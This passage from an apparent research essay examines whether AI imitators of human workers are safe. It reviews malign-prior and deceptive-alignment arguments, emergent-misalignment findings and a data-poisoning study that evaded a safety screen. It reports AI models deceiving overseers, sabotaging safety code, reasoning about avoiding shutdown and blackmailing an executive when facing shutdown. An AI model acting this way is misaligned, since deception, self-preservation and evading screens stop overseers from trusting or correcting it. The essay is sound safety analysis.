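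Cohen and Hutter reply that the program with the beings is longer than it needs to be. The beings don't know whose data they have to match, so they must pick at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A program without beings could pick from the same worlds directly. Both programs have to specify the chosen world and where in it the data come from, so the beings only add length. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If the beings add 50 bits, their program has less than a quadrillionth of the weight of the direct one. Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own world too.

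Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, argues that the comparison is closer than this. The ideal predictor's prior doesn't specify that it is running on a computer, so it doesn't favor data from a robot's sensor over data from the inside of a star. An ordinary explanation of the data therefore needs extra bits to specify an inhabited planet and a decision-maker on it. The explanation involving the beings avoids most of those extra bits, because the beings would only want to influence decision-makers.

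Wyeth also says the beings would need a universe with simple laws, early evolution, a strong wish to influence other universes, and a great deal of computing power. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the ideal predictor is probably not dangerous in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that no program can compute the ideal predictor, so beings inside a program could not run it, and it is unclear how they would search for places where someone uses it.

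Cohen and Hutter's reply seems strong against hypotheses involving the beings, but it does not cover simpler hypotheses that also fail at particular moments. Cohen's own theorem about KL penalties relies on one, a program that changes its behaviour when some event first happens, so earlier data provide no evidence against it. The practical question is how much weight such hypotheses have. The dispute over how often a cautious imitator must ask for help also centred on this question.

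### An imitator that waits for training to end

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they call *deceptive alignment*. Training might produce a network that contains a *subagent*, a part with aims of its own. If the subagent understood that training changes whatever fails to match the data, it would copy people faithfully during training to protect itself, then pursue its own aims after release. Tests on recorded sessions could not distinguish it from an honest imitator. Hubinger and colleagues say only that this might happen.

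Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, so applying the argument to imitation takes an extra step. They also doubt that the subagent would believe, as it would have to, that it runs on a machine in a lasting world, that training alters it, and that its outputs will one day affect that world. During training it never sees its outputs affect anything outside the network, and it can help predict a person's next action without considering what happens afterward.

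This point is weaker for language models than for other imitators, because the training text of language models includes accounts of how developers train, test and release them. Predicting that text well requires some of the knowledge the subagent would need.

An experiment by Anthropic, reported in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), shows that a model can use such knowledge. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards it could earn by cheating. Nobody trained it to deceive, but it began to hide its aims, and in one case it reasoned that revealing them would lead to its shutdown. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), half of its answers to simple questions such as "What are your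 goals?" involved such deceptive reasoning. In 12 percent of trials it sabotaged code for safety research. However, the training rewarded success, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim that such training is safe.

Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the subagent could not survive training. Part of the network must work out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which requires no computation. Training would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If it then trains only on pictures, its ability to identify artists fades. They don't consider the objection conclusive, because it depends on how the parts of the network share parameters.

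It also depends on how much the network still has to learn. Once a network matches its demonstrators exactly, the average update is zero for every parameter, including the subagent's. Real networks never reach that point, but a very large one may have so much spare capacity that training puts little pressure on any particular part. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger on how a subagent would arise, since log-loss doesn't reward aims that don't improve prediction.

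They answer three other arguments more briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a predictor must decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions would seek control of all resources to improve its accuracy. They reply that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the computation. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends has that ability itself and could use it to gain control. They reply that computing a plan does not carry it out. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story suggests that a text imitator might come to see its own words as the story of an AI that takes over the world, and continue that story. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a copy of an author wouldn't either.

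### When people write about dangerous AI

There is now evidence for a milder version of Branwen's idea. In 2025 tests, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email system of a fictional company. The emails indicated that the model would soon be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model often resorted to deception or blackmail, in up to 96 percent of the relevant scenarios, according to Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* Other companies' models sometimes behaved similarly badly in such dilemmas, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that later training failed to remove it.

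If that explanation is right, the model was imitating people accurately. Few people blackmail their colleagues, but authors who write about an AI facing shutdown often have it do something like that. A language model learns both what people do and what they write about machines, so when it plays a machine, it may act like the ones in fiction. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen explains why human fiction would not supply a working plan for taking over the world, but it doesn't rule out blackmail, because any author can write a threatening email.

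A model's behaviour changes with the text it is trained on. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes research in which discussion of AI in the training data increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45 to 9 percent. An assistant trained only on clerks' sessions would not have been trained on stories about AI, but a company would more likely start from a general language model, which has been trained on many.

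### Narrow training with broad effects

A company can't always estimate how dangerous a copy's faults will be by looking through its training records, because the faults may not resemble any in the records. Emergent misalignment is an example. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on examples that contained only code, deliberately written to be insecure (recounted in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the model suggested a bored user try random expired medications, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

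In a follow-up experiment that is closer to ordinary imitation, some of the same researchers trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home. The bird names were harmless, but the model apparently inferred what kind of person would use them and imitated that person on other subjects.

*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* favours an explanation in which a language model learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and fine-tuning provides evidence about which one it should be. This would fit a surprising result from Anthropic's cheating experiment. Instructions that allowed cheating greatly reduced the model's other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. A person who cheats is probably dishonest if they were warned not to, but not necessarily if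 they had permission.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer the question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, and concluded that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

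The fault also doesn't have to spread. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the trained subject if a KL penalty restricts it. Without the penalty, it tends to learn general misbehaviour, which has a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it often cheated on graded tasks but refused ordinary harmful requests unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

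The explanations suggest different dangers for an imitator of clerks. If personas are the cause, a batch of dishonest sessions in the training data could affect the assistant's behaviour everywhere. If the cause is closeness to the training data, the assistant should behave worst in situations like those in the dishonest sessions, where the company would know to look.

Betley and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about ordinary records, because its examples were harmful by design and all of one kind. A million sessions by mostly conscientious clerks would contain few examples like that. Narrow good training may also lead to broader good behaviour, as Qureshi notes in a summary of 80,000 Hours's interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original discovery. If so, copying decent people on routine work would help the assistant behave decently in cases the records don't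 cover.

But records can cause trouble even if they contain nothing malicious. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no example is obviously harmful. It identifies direct responses and failed attempts to use software tools as possible causes, and logs of office work would probably contain plenty of both. This kind of training damages caution that developers had added to the model, so the damage doesn't by itself show that the model becomes less like the clerks.

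Inspecting the records one by one may not reveal the problem either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still misaligned a smaller research model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), no single example looked harmful, and the pattern appeared only across thousands of them. The researchers deliberately made the test favor Claude, which had full access to the screen and did not have to make the data resemble real training data. Clerks are not trying to corrupt the assistant, so the experiment gives little reason to expect their records to have the same effect by accident. But it means that a clean inspection is weak evidence of safety, especially if someone may have tampered with the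 data.

### How safe are the people being copied?

Even a perfect copy is only as safe as the clerks it copies would be in its place. But their good record comes only from situations they have met, working at human speed, under laws and alongside colleagues.

Suppose a clerk tries to erase the wrong customer's records once in ten million sessions, and a supervisor stops 99 of every 100 such attempts. Wrongful erasures then happen once in a billion sessions, as in the running example. An assistant that copies the clerk without error but works without a supervisor will erase the wrong customer's records once in ten million sessions, which is 100 times the rate for the supervised clerk.

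The assistant's speed also removes the chance to catch an error after only a few cases. A clerk who misunderstands a new rule might mishandle ten cases before a colleague notices, while other clerks apply the rule correctly. Every copy of the assistant would misunderstand the rule in the same way, and at ten million sessions a day, the copies would handle more than 400,000 within an hour.

Copies of one model may not be able to replace human colleagues as a check on each other. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes research in which organizations of AI agents did better on business goals than single agents of the same model but worse on ethics, because responsibility was spread among the agents. A good record for one assistant working alone may therefore be weak evidence of how many copies would behave together.

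The same doubt applies to the premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument. Nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show how many people would do it given the chance. Many people seek wealth and power, and some might go much further if nothing stopped them. An imitator with unusual abilities would be in a position for which there are no human records. It might continue the restraint it had seen in ordinary life, or act as it predicts a person with that much power would.

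This objection is weaker against Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction than against their claim about control. Someone who wanted to rule humanity would still have reasons to keep family, friends and subjects alive. But a copy of an ambitious person could do enormous harm short of extinction, and their argument gives much less assurance against that.

Some of the clerks' safeguards are easy to keep. The company can still require a supervisor's approval before the assistant erases anything, limit how many cases it handles before someone checks a sample, and withhold powers that no clerk ever had. Each measure keeps the assistant closer to the conditions under which the clerks earned their record, but removes some of the speed and independence that made it attractive.
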